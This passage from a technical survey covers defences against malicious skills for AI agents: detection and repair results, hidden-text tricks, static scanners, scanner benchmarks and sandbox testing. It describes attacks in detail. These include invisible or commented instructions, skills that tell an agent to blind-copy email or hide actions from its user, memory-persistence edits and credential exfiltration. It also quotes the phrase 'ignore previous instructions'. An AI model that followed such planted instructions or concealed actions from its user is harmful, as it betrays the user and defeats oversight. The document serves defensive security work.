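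Zhang and colleagues first tested detection on 84 pairs of skills, each with a clean version and one containing a malicious instruction. A language model judging the skills directly caught 16 of the malicious versions. The text check caught 79 but raised roughly 18 false alarms on the clean ones. The full system caught all 84 with no false alarms, although 84 clean skills are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3%.

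Repair was harder, and at least half of the successful attacks still worked after it. On 155 cases from another benchmark, repair reduced the number of successful attacks from 60 to 30 with the model GPT-5.5 and from 72 to 46 with GPT-5.4. It never made a safe case unsafe. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 98 of the tasks after repair, but the attack also succeeded in 16 of those. The paper gives no completion rate for the unrepaired skills, so the effect of repair on usefulness is unknown.

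The third test covered the writing of new skills, on 187 tasks:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Tasks that passed the safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a skill | 32 (17%) | 95 (51%) |
| Skill straight from the generator | 56 (30%) | 141 (75%) |
| Skill after checking and refinement | 99 (53%) | 187 (100%) |

The gain in completed tasks is more convincing than the safety score, because the benchmark's own verifiers judged task completion. The safety score comes from three kinds of probe and relies on the broker's records, which the refiner also uses, so a perfect score is close to what the loop was built to produce. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the text check, the test runs and the refinement, and it includes no rival system for writing skills.

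This kind of check could well detect that version 5 of the release-notes skill publishes without permission, if a test scenario reached that step. It would reveal nothing about the real style guide, because an imitation service would supply the page.

### What tests, approval and rollback cost

Testing skills before storing them requires no human involvement, so the agent keeps most of its autonomy. But testing takes computing time and can remove steps that the agent needs. SafeEvolve, a defence from Mao and colleagues, shows this trade-off. When the agent writes a skill, one model marks unsafe passages and another may delete or narrow them but may not add text. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and it retires those that repeatedly appear in harmful runs. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works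 on a few harmless tasks.

The results below come from OpenClaw with a single model, after the agent had learned from a mix of malicious and harmless tasks. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security add-ons for OpenClaw.

| Safeguard | Later tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Later tasks with harm | Later tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
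| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve is clearly best at keeping unsafe skills out of use. It beat SecureClaw on actual harm by only one task out of 150, and it completed far fewer tasks. The case for checking skills as they are written therefore rests mainly on the first column, because an unsafe skill that stays in the library could still do harm under another model or in a product without the add-on.

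Requiring human approval reduces autonomy more, because the agent can't use a lesson until someone has read it. Hermes has a setting, off by default, that holds every edit until the user has seen what changed. OpenClaw's draft mode holds only the edits that come from background learning. Once 50 drafts are waiting, the background reviews save nothing new, so background learning eventually stops if the user ignores the queue. A read-only skill folder prevents edits altogether.

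The evidence for user approval is weaker than the evidence for testing. The documentation for these products doesn't report how many bad edits users catch. In Mao and colleagues' study, a model rated how legitimate the dangerous step in each unsafe skill would look to a reviewer, and the average without safeguards was 3.9 out of 5. Reviewers who only glance at a plausible edit may therefore miss a problem, which is another reason to show them the sources and test results along with the text.

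Rollback leaves the agent free to learn and undoes changes only when something has gone wrong. Li's survey describes a system called PSN that automatically reverses a tentative change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. If each task either passes or fails, one additional failure is enough to trigger the reversal. This makes the check sensitive to skills that stop working, but it wouldn't reverse version 5 of the release-notes skill, which does its job and publishes the result.

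For changes like that one, a person has to notice the problem while the old version still exists. Restoring version 4 would stop the agent from publishing the next set of notes before anyone has seen them, but it would not retract the set already published.

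## Text that people cannot see but models read

A skill can mislead a reviewer even if nothing in it changes after the review, because its folder can contain text that reaches the model but never appears on the reviewer's screen. This part of the inspection–execution gap is the easiest to close, because the hidden text is already in the folder during the review.

### Three views of one file

Someone who opens SKILL.md on GitHub or in a marketplace normally sees the *rendered page*, in which software has turned the Markdown marks into headings and lists. The file itself is a series of *stored characters*. Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all the world's writing systems, gives each character a number called its code point. The agent software prepares the file to produce the *text the model receives*.

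Suppose the author of the release-notes skill adds a comment that asks colleagues not to reorder the steps, and puts a small tool emoji in front of the word "fixes". The three views then differ in several places:

| Part of SKILL.md | Rendered page | Stored characters | Text the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment to colleagues | Nothing | The comment | The comment |
| Tool emoji | One symbol | Two code points | Both code points, in the form of tokens |
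| Injected `git log` command | The command | The command | In Claude Code, the command's output |

The first two views differ because some markup is meant to be hidden. Markdown allows HTML comments, which a renderer leaves out. *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that the model reads the raw text as instructions, so a comment carries as much weight as any visible line.

The text in a skill file can differ from the text the model receives when agent software changes or filters the file first. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that in a February 2026 retest of a skill containing invisible characters, Claude Code now detected them and refused. Claude's web app had no such protection at the time, and the post leaves open whether the change in Claude Code was deliberate.

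Models don't always act on the invisible text they receive. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) examined 8,308 outputs from five models and found that which invisible encoding a model followed depended on its provider. Giving the models tools raised compliance with the hidden instructions by orders of magnitude. An agent that runs skills has tools, so testing its model without them could badly understate the risk.

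### What VirusTotal found

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files, has the largest count so far of hidden text in malicious skills. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, of which it classed 6,637 as malicious. Some 62% of the malicious skills contain no malicious code at all, only harmful instructions in plain language. In 90 of them (1.4%), the author had hidden the instruction:

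| Method | Malicious skills | Why a reviewer misses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 56 | It comes after 78 to 825 blank lines, where the file seems to have ended |
| HTML comments | 28 | Web pages and Markdown previews leave it out |
| Invisible Unicode characters | 6 | Most editors, terminals and browsers display nothing |

These are lower bounds. VirusTotal counted a skill only if the instruction its own system had flagged was in the hidden part, so a hidden instruction that the system missed isn't in the table. The table also reflects the habits of rather few authors. Half of the 28 skills with comments use one to register the agent with an outside hub, and the six Unicode skills carry only four distinct messages, some of them harmless demonstrations. (One of the six offers to check an agent's memory files for invisible text.)

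More than 18% of these skills were malicious, which can't be true of marketplaces in general. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. Their standard was stricter because they required evidence from running the skill. But hidden text was rare there too. They labelled 632 harmful or risky elements in the 157 skills, and 16 of these (2.5%) were instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters.

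### Comments and blank lines

To find comments, a reviewer has to open the raw file, which GitHub offers alongside the rendered page. Searching it for `<!--`, the mark that opens an HTML comment, finds them all. Most will be harmless, like licence notices or the note to colleagues above. The reviewer should still read each one as carefully as a numbered step, because the model may well treat it as one.

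Blank lines can hide text in the raw file that is visible on the rendered page. A Markdown renderer closes up a run of blank lines, so text after 700 of them usually appears directly below the rest of the page, but in the raw file it is many screens further down. A reviewer who reads the raw file, as is usually advised, should therefore also jump to the last line. The line count is another quick clue. The original SKILL.md of the release-notes skill has 18 lines, so a count of 750 would need explaining. VirusTotal warns that scanners that truncate long files may also miss text at the end.

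### Checking one line character by character

Most invisible characters have legitimate uses. Some join two emoji into one or mark where a long word may break. Others switch the direction of text, which is useful when a Hebrew or Arabic sentence contains an English name. These direction-changing characters alter the order of text on the screen but not the order in which the file stores it. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* that they could make the program code a human reviewer sees differ from the code that is compiled.

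Step 2 of the release-notes skill, with its new emoji, looks like this in an editor:

```text
2. Sort the changes above into new features, 🛠️ fixes and other changes.
```

The check goes as follows:

1. Read the stored file, not text copied from a web page, and decode it as UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode. If the decoding fails, stop and find out why.
2. Set aside every character with a code point from 32 to 126. These are the space and the visible letters, digits and punctuation marks of a standard English keyboard.
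3. List every other character with its position, code point and official name. Ordinary line breaks and tabs can be left out.
4. Look for an innocent explanation for each character on the list.
5. Remove whatever has no use, save the file and run the check again.

For this line, step 3 might produce three results:

| Position | Code point | Official name | Visible? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
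| 46 | U+1F6E0 | Hammer and wrench | Yes | The label for fixes |
| 47 | U+FE0F | Variation selector-16 | No | Asks for the colour version of the emoji |
| 64 | U+200B | Zero width space | No | Allows a line break, but a space already follows |

The first two belong together and are legitimate. The zero width space has no use here and was most likely copied from a web page along with the words. A single one can't carry a message, and the author can delete it without changing how the line looks. One of the skills VirusTotal analysed had a line that seemed empty but contained 182 characters, which is enough to carry a message. A reviewer should use a decoding tool to convert such characters into readable text.

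For a skill in Persian or Japanese, step 3 would list most of the file. The check instead needs to search for invisible characters, which Unicode lists under the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. Some harmless text still matches. Persian uses a zero width non-joiner inside ordinary words, and the emoji for a woman at a computer contains a zero width joiner.

The most suspicious group is the tag characters, an invisible copy of the basic English character set (U+E0000 to U+E007F). They also have a legitimate use. The emoji for the Scottish flag, for example, contains six of them. Embrace The Red published a scanner that allows for such cases by raising an alarm only at more than ten tag characters in a row or more than 100 scattered invisible characters. The scanner found mostly emoji in OpenClaw's marketplace and OpenAI's skill collection, along with a few test cases from other security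 scanners.

A scanner that searches for words should first convert different versions of the same text to one standard form (*normalise* it). VirusTotal recommends removing zero-width characters, decoding or rejecting tag characters, and collapsing runs of blank lines before applying any other rule. In one of its six Unicode samples, a person could read the harmful sentence, and the invisible characters only prevented keyword rules from matching it.

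Programming languages have a "normalise" function that applies Unicode's standard forms, but these leave zero-width characters in place, so a scanner has to remove them in a separate step. It is also a mistake to scan a cleaned copy and then install the original, because V(S), in the notation used earlier, would then be a file that the agent never loads. Either the agent should load the cleaned file, or the scanner should report what it removed and let a person decide. Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. For example, removing the joiner from the emoji of a woman at a computer leaves a woman followed by a computer.

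### Images and files that nobody opens

A skill may include pictures, and many current models can read the words in them. For example, the release-notes folder might contain a screenshot of well-formatted notes for the model to imitate. A text scanner finds no sentences in the screenshot because the file stores pixels. A person glancing at it may overlook a line in small or pale type that the model can still read.

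Reviewers can use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn text in images into ordinary text, then read it along with the other instructions. Agent software often shrinks a large image before passing it to the model, so it makes sense to run OCR on both the original and the reduced version. Reviewers also need to read the text description and other metadata stored with the image.

OCR can misread or miss words, so an empty result is weaker evidence than a clean list of code points. VirusTotal's three categories don't include images, so its counts don't measure how common it is to hide text in them. For many skills, the simplest solution is to leave images out. The release-notes skill could show its example as text.

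Some text, such as that in the Paperclip campaign's setup document, escapes review only because nobody opens the file that contains it. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the harmful or risky elements in SKILL.md, 8.5% in scripts, and 7.3% in configuration files and elsewhere. Someone who reads only SKILL.md would miss about one in six of these elements. For example, one skill included a configuration file with ready-made login details that connected anyone who installed the skill to the attacker's workspace.

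The remedy is to list every file in the folder and its subfolders, including those whose names begin with a dot, which many file browsers hide by default. The reviewer should be able to say what each file is for and which step uses it. The release-notes folder should contain SKILL.md, the formatting script and perhaps the screenshot. A file called `setup.md` that no step mentions would deserve a close look, since an agent exploring the folder could still open it. Compiled files need separate treatment because they may not match the source code beside them.

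If a skill is a copy of a well-known one, comparing the two folders line by line is often quicker than reading everything. Liu and colleagues describe a copied presentation skill of 487 lines, three more than the original. The extra lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which secretly uploaded the user's files. The lines were visible, but a reader is unlikely to notice them among the other 484.

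### Instructions to keep the user in the dark

Checking a file for invisible characters means comparing each stored character with the list, so anyone who runs the same check on the same file will get the same result. The check works equally well on text that arrives later, such as the style guide, provided the agent software runs it before the model reads the text.

These checks show whether a person can see what the model will read, but they can't detect harmful intent in ordinary prose. For example, the agent's edit that dropped library updates from the release notes contains only normal letters. Perfect checks for all three hiding methods would find only 1.4% of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's collection, because the others hid nothing. The checks are still worth running because they take seconds, and a long hidden sentence is strong evidence that someone wanted to deceive the reviewer.

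The hardest sentences to judge are visible ones that tell the agent to hide something from its user. Liu and colleagues labelled 20 such secrecy instructions in the malicious skills they studied, along with 16 pieces of hidden text. One email skill told the agent to blind-copy certain messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. Another skill banned the tool that lets an agent ask its user a question. Instructions like these are dangerous because many users rely on the agent's own account of what it did, so they may not notice a harmful step that the agent leaves out.

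VirusTotal saw similar instructions but gives no count, because words such as "silently" are also common in legitimate skills and simple rules couldn't reliably separate the two. The release-notes skill shows why:

- "Run the formatting script silently" spares the user a screen of progress messages.
- "Publish the notes silently" keeps the user from learning that customers can already read them.

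A reviewer can usefully ask whether the instruction conceals an action with effects outside the conversation, such as sending, publishing, deleting or installing something. Answering still takes a person or language model that understands the text, and the answer won't always be clear, as with the brand-landingpage skill's instruction not to bother the user.

Several skills in VirusTotal's collection contain instructions for the agent to write entries into its permanent memory or configuration files, where they can keep influencing it after the user removes the skill. VirusTotal recommends requiring the user's explicit approval before any skill can change these files. This protection doesn't depend on judging the skill's wording, so the agent would have to ask even if the skill contained an instruction to keep quiet.

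## What can be learned from a skill without running it

A reviewer who can see every character the model will read still has to work out what the skill would do. Static analysis automates part of this work, using methods that range from matching single phrases to having a language model read the instructions. Most scanners combine several of these methods.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes text or code that often appears in harmful skills, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. A scanner compares every file in the skill with every rule and reports the file and line of each match. The documentation for *SkillSpector*, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, lists 64 patterns in 16 categories. A critical finding adds 50 points to a skill's risk score, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, the scanner multiplies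 the total by 1.3. If the final score is above 50, the scanner recommends against installing the skill.

Suppose the formatting script in the release-notes skill uses a Markdown library without a fixed version and starts a separate program to check spelling. Three rules could then match:

| Finding | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The header pre-approves commands with a wildcard | Medium | 10 |
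| The library has no fixed version | Low | 5 |
| The script starts another program | High | 25 |

The total is 40 × 1.3 = 52 points, so the scanner advises against installing a harmless skill. Each finding is accurate, and the first is a real fault. But most of the score comes from the spelling check and none from the style guide, the part of the skill that deserves the most concern. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, sensibly treat a rule match as supporting evidence, not proof of malice.

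### Following data through a script

Many harmless programs read a password or contact a server, so taint tracking checks whether data flows from the first step to the second. The scanner parses the script, labels sensitive data where it enters (the source), and follows the label through assignments and function calls. If labelled data reaches a point where it leaves the program or gets executed (a sink), the scanner reports the whole path.

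Version 5 of the release-notes skill publishes the notes. Suppose the agent added these lines to the script:

```python
token = os.environ["RELEASE_TOKEN"]
header = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + token}
requests.post(site, headers=header, data=notes)
```

1. The first line reads an access key from the computer's settings, so `token` receives the label "credential".
2. The second line builds `header` from `token`, so the label passes to `header`.
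3. The third line sends `header` to a server, which is a sink. The scanner reports a path from a credential to the network.

SkillSpector rates this kind of path as critical, and the resulting 50 × 1.3 = 65 points are enough by themselves for it to recommend against installing. But programs normally log in to a publishing service this way, and a thief's script would differ only in the address in `site`.

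The method also depends on the programming language, since many tools trace data well in Python but much less well in JavaScript or shell scripts. Whatever the language, it can't follow the most important path in the release-notes skill, because text from the style guide reaches the agent's actions through the model rather than the code, and the model has no variables for a scanner to label.

### SkillsMetric: a combined score

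Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, tested how far static analysis can go when a scanner adds several methods together. Their tool runs five stages and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100:

| Stage | What it looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Dangerous keywords and commands, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
| Statistical anomaly | Text whose statistics suggest encoded or encrypted content | 0.20 |
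| Taint tracking | Paths from sensitive data to a sink | 0.30 |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software libraries | 0.15 |
| Capability mismatch | Behaviour in the code that SKILL.md doesn't declare | 0.10 |

The tool flags a skill at 25 points. It adds 5 points if two independent stages react and 10 if three or more do. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand, and taint tracking has the highest weight because complete paths are rare in harmless code. A complete path gets the full taint score, which adds 30 points and is enough to flag the skill without points from any other stage.

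The test used 2,266 skills, of which 2,000 were real and harmless. The researchers created the other 266, which were malicious, mostly by inserting attacks into real harmless skills. The tool achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.93, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen malicious skill a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 93% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

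AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold lies, but a marketplace has to choose one. The F1 score measures the result of that choice. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged skills that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In a five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, the tool had a precision of 89.4%, a recall of 62.2% and an F1 of 73.4%. At the fixed threshold of 25, precision was only 63.4% and F1 was 62.9%. The tool then caught 166 of the 266 malicious skills, missing more than a third despite an AUC of 0.93, and wrongly flagged about 96 of the 2,000 harmless ones.

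The results varied a great deal across the 16 attack types, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Attack types | Skills | Detected | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code | 8 | 209 | 143 (68%) | 28% to 93% |
| Damage to the computer or its settings | 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) | 0% to 67% |
| Manipulation through language or trust | 4 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 33% to 100% |

Chen and colleagues detected 93% of the skills that send data out, because taint tracking can follow the path the data takes. They detected 42% of the skills that use prompt injection, where the harm is in written instructions to the agent, and only because blocks of code embedded in the text triggered the pattern rules.

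The tool detected none of the 11 host-destruction skills, which delete the user's files or change their permissions. These skills use the same standard functions as clean-up scripts, so the formatting script could delete old drafts with the same function that another script uses to delete the user's projects. No data leaves the computer, so taint tracking finds no sink. The libraries are ordinary, and the code contains nothing encoded. A rule against every deletion would flag many harmless skills. Tidying up differs from destruction only in which folder the script deletes and whether the user still wanted it, and the skill's files may not show what the user wanted. Eleven skills are too few to show that the true detection rate is zero, but the explanation would apply to a larger sample too.

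### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

Capability mismatch has the lowest weight in SkillsMetric because skill authors declare capabilities inconsistently. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) base their whole method on comparing a skill's declared capabilities with its actual ones. Unit 42, the research team at their employer, the security company Palo Alto Networks, presented the method to a wider audience in *Trust No Skill*.

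The method, BIV for short, uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as writing files, making web requests and reading credentials. For a skill s, it builds two sets from this list. D(s) contains the capabilities that the skill declares in its header and descriptions, and A(s) contains those that its code and instructions use. Ordinary parsers read the structured fields and the code, and a language model reads the prose. The model has to quote a passage for every capability it reports, and the software discards a claim if the quotation isn't in the file. BIV then computes two differences:

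- U(s) = A(s) \ D(s), what the skill does without declaring it.
- O(s) = D(s) \ A(s), what it declares but never does.

U(s) is the more dangerous set, while O(s) is mostly left over from templates. The release-notes skill might produce this comparison:

| | Original version | Version 5, with the publishing code |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Run commands, read project files | The same |
| Actual | Run commands, read project files, write files, fetch a web page | The same, plus read and send a credential |
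| Undeclared | Write files, fetch a web page | The same, plus read and send a credential |

The author could declare the undeclared items in the original by adding a sentence to the description. The comparison is more useful for version 5, where it shows that the agent's edits gave the skill access to a credential without changing the header.

Wu and colleagues applied BIV to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent. The 80.0% figure is more reliable than the split between oversight and hostile intent. Two people checked a sample of 150 mismatches, and where both reached a decision, the evidence supported the claim in 88% to 98% of cases.

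Nobody checked the labels for intent in the same way, and some of them follow from rather crude rules. One rule labels an undeclared credential combined with an outgoing connection as credential theft. BIV records that data goes to the network but not to which address, so version 5 of the release-notes skill could receive this label for logging in to the team's own site. The 18.9% may therefore include many ordinary logins. The 96% of undeclared instructions to control or deceive the agent that counted as hostile also means little, because the classifier's first rule assigns that label to all of them.

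BIV can also detect malicious skills if a language model judges each skill together with the extracted evidence. On 906 skills, it achieved an F1 of 0.949, with 93% recall and a false-positive rate of 2.2%. But the team generated most of the malicious skills itself, using other researchers' published methods. On the subset with real malicious skills, F1 fell to 0.68, and BIV caught 28 of 44, compared with 14 for the same model without the evidence. Forty-four skills are a small sample, but the evidence also helped on the larger synthetic sets.

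In one case, a skill for editing presentations declared only file access, but one line in a long script hid code that connected the computer to an outsider's server. Two models judged the skill safe even when given the evidence. BIV still flagged it because a fixed rule overrides the model when the evidence in the code is serious enough.

### Linking evidence across files

Sometimes each file in a skill looks acceptable and the harm lies in how they work together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, give the example of a skill that claims to diagnose connection problems:

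- SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic information.
- A configuration file names the folder for the bundle, an upload address, and a command that copies the user's cloud credentials into the folder.
- A script sends the contents of the folder to the address.

Someone who reads only the script sees an upload of diagnostic files, which matches the skill's description. MalSkills, the researchers' detector, reconstructs the connection in three stages. It first uses fixed rules and a language model to extract every sensitive operation from the prose, code and configuration. It then builds a graph linking each operation to the files, addresses and data it uses. In the example, a path connects the copied credentials to the uploaded bundle because they are the same data. Finally, the tool compares the graph with known harmful patterns, and a language model checks whether the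 operations together fit the skill's purpose.

For version 5 of the release-notes skill, the graph would connect the `git log` command and the style guide in SKILL.md to notes.md, and notes.md to the upload in the script. A reviewer could see at once that text written by outside contributors ends up on a public website, but the team would have to decide whether it wants that.

On 200 real skills, half of them malicious, MalSkills had an F1 of 0.93, with 92% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%. Cisco's scanner caught slightly more but wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless skills. When the researchers removed the language model's final judgement from MalSkills, the false-positive rate rose to 49%, but removing the fixed patterns for the graph changed nothing. The patterns may still save money by reducing the model's work, as Wang and colleagues argue, but on this test the accuracy came from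 collecting the evidence thoroughly and having a model interpret it. F1 also varied with the choice of model, from 0.76 to 0.93 across five models.

The team then used MalSkills to scan 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those 400, 262 came from three marketplaces that already scan or check their skills. Nobody read the other 149,488 skills, so the review can't show how many malicious ones MalSkills missed.

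Wu and colleagues' BIV classifier rated 8.8% of the skills in OpenClaw's registry as malicious. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from the same marketplace, or 0.6%. The collections differ, and 0.6% is a lower bound, but the gap suggests that most of the skills BIV flagged were harmless.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge a skill directly. The scanner sends it the skill's text with a prompt describing the threats to look for, and the model returns findings, explanations and often a verdict. This is the only static method that can interpret step 1 of the release-notes skill as a person would and detect that the agent must *follow* a page outside the folder.

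The skill isn't malicious, so a benchmark that sorts skills into malicious and harmless would count blocking it as a false alarm. But a reviewer who is worried about the inspection–execution gap wants to know about step 1. A better scanner reports the two issues separately. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from the security company Snyk that reports malicious content as critical and outside dependencies that could control the agent as a medium risk. It found such dependencies in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub.

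The broadest comparison comes from Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, and tested those that use a language model with three different ones. Each cell shows recall first and then the false-positive rate:

| Scanner | Rules only | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7% / 0% | – |
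| skillscan-security | 85% / 50% | – |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 36% / 12% | 88–95% / 17–18% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 52% / 17% | 69–94% / 7–22% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | – | 80–88% / 7–14% |
| skill-vetter | – | 92–95% / 6–31% |

Adding a model clearly raises recall, but its effect on false alarms depends on its role. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings but can't remove the ones the rules produce, so false alarms can only increase. In SkillSpector, the model reviews the rules' findings and may discard them. With two of the three models, this reduced false alarms but also discarded some correct findings.

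When a model judge misses a malicious skill, it has often detected the problem and excused it, as in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses. In 92 of them, the model dismissed harmful instructions because the folder contained no executable code to carry them out. An agent may carry out the instructions itself, so this argument is reasonable for an ordinary program but not for a skill. The Gen Agent Trust Hub audit of the brand-landingpage skill contains a similar mistake. It noted the outside link but described the installation as standard procedure.

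Model judges are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with the same model and settings. On a set of real skills, SkillSpector's verdict changed between runs for 57% of them and AI-Infra-Guard's for 64%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so someone who scans a skill once may not learn of this problem from a published F1 score. Cisco's scanner can optionally repeat the model's analysis and keep the findings that appear in a majority of runs.

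Snyk's scanner, which combines several model judges with fixed rules, has the most impressive figures. Its critical-level checks caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. However, the team found the malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner had flagged, so the recall figure is weak evidence about malicious skills the scanner missed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the figure holds only for their test set.

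### False alarms in everyday use

In November 2026, a small test showed what rules alone are like to live with. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft, which runs a group of AI agents. They left the language model off. The scanner reported 276 high or critical findings, and they read every one:

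| Their judgement | Findings |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 |
| Accurate, but not malicious | 7 |
| False | 269 |

Many of the false findings came from documentation and test files. Some skills quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent about such phrases. Workloft's own security scripts triggered the scanner because they contained the credential patterns they are meant to block. Likewise, when Chen and colleagues scanned 138,133 public SKILL.md files with SkillsMetric, the highest scores belonged mostly to legitimate security tools.

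Alfred and Bob also wrote ten malicious skills to see whether the scanner would stop them. It blocked nine when they set it to reject any skill with a high or critical finding. The tenth contained a JavaScript file that sent the computer's settings to an outside server. SkillSpector detected the transfer but rated it only medium, because its taint tracking doesn't cover JavaScript. Under the scanner's default verdict, which depends on the total score, four of the ten would have passed. But the stricter setting would also block 41 of the 107 harmless items, so Alfred and Bob treat a block as a request for human review.

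This was one organisation's test on ten attacks it wrote itself, so nine out of ten is not a reliable estimate of recall. The false alarms are more credible because they are consistent with a much larger sample. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's published reports on about 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it recommended against installing 45.8% of them. Users who see that warning on nearly half of all skills will soon stop reading it.

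Yang and colleagues also examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms in their own test. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or to settings and data on the user's computer. Nearly half of these involved normal use of a service. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued the key. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, but in almost all of these no attacker could control the code's input. In both groups, the scanner detected a sensitive operation but didn't establish whether it served the skill's purpose.

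### The case for scanning anyway

Besides raising false alarms, scanners can miss attacks. In tests for *SkillSentry* (2026), researchers rewrote harmful skills without changing their effect, and most existing scanners either stopped recognising them or caught them only by flagging nearly everything.

Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation states that a scan without findings doesn't mean a skill is free of risk, and that human review remains essential. Scanner developers still argue for scanning because it takes very little effort and removes the crudest attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that holding back skills with critical findings until someone has reviewed them would stop a very large class of today's malicious skills. This seems right for attacks like the ClawHavoc campaign, whose skills posed as legitimate tools but carried harmful links, commands or code in files that a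 scanner can read.

Chen and colleagues propose checking skills in three layers, starting with static analysis. SkillsMetric processes 142 skills per second, so it can scan 138,133 SKILL.md files in about 16 minutes. A language model, at roughly one skill per second, would need 38 hours. Chen and colleagues would therefore send the model only the skills that the scan finds suspicious, about 2% of the total, and run skills in a sandbox as the last layer.

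Under this plan, the model checks only the skills that the first layer flags, and in their own test that layer missed more than a third of the malicious ones. The plan also saves less money than it seems to. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the most accurate combination of scanner and model cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, or about $160 for all 138,133 skills. A marketplace can therefore afford to run a model on every skill. It can still use the fast rules to reject obvious cases early, without treating a low score as clearance.

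Scanning also improves harmless skills. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends a repair for each type of finding, such as declaring a missing permission or pinning a library's version. The release-notes skill's author could replace the wildcards with exact commands, pin the Markdown library's version and mention the style guide in the description. These changes would lower the skill's SkillSpector score from 52 to 32.5 and change the recommendation from "do not install" to "caution". The remaining points would come from the spelling check, and the style guide's text could still change.

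## What running a skill in a sandbox reveals

Running a skill can settle questions that its files leave open. One skill in a public benchmark included a clean-up script that, according to its documentation, would ask before deleting anything. A language model that judged the skill from its files accepted this claim. *SkillSentry* describes a system that tested the claim by putting decoy files where the script would look and running the skill without confirming any deletion. The script deleted files anyway. In a second run without the skill, the decoys remained. SkillsMetric's static analysis had missed this kind of harm.

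A test run still shows only one E(S, u, ρ), for a task and configuration the tester chose. How informative a clean result is depends on that choice and on what the sandbox can record.

### How SkillDetonate follows a skill

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, describe SkillDetonate, a detector released in July 2026 that ignores how a skill looks and judges only what it does. Its evidence comes from system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or contact a server. A test goes like this:

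1. An ordinary agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, loads the skill inside an isolated container and follows its instructions.
2. A layer between the agent and the disk answers every request for a file. The skill's own files open normally. A sensitive file, such as a login key, returns a marker like `#data1` in place of its contents. For any other file, the layer replies that it doesn't exist.
3. If the skill writes a new instruction file into its own folder, SkillDetonate feeds the file back to the agent, which follows it in the same session.
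4. The operating system's kernel records the system calls, and SkillDetonate joins them into a graph of programs and files.
5. Two rules turn the graph into a verdict. Marked data must not reach a server outside a list of trusted addresses. The skill must not write outside a list of permitted folders, or install or run a program from an untrusted source.

Step 3 exists because the delivered folder may not contain every instruction the agent will follow. SkillDetonate therefore tests the skill's whole runtime closure. In version 2 of the release-notes skill, the agent saved a copy of the style guide in the skill's folder. A scanner that read the folder before the run would miss this copy, but SkillDetonate would give it to the agent as further instructions and observe the result.

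Steps 2 and 4 apply taint tracking to running programs instead of source code. When a program reads a marked file, SkillDetonate labels every file that the program writes afterwards. Compressing or encoding the data doesn't remove the label, because the label is attached to programs and files rather than to the characters in the data. The approach is cautious, so it could presumably also label a harmless log file that the same program wrote.

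The markers also make it possible to trace data through the model, which static taint tracking can't do. In the sandbox, the model receives the marker `#data1` in place of the real key. If `#data1` later appears in a command the model writes, the data must have come from the marked file.

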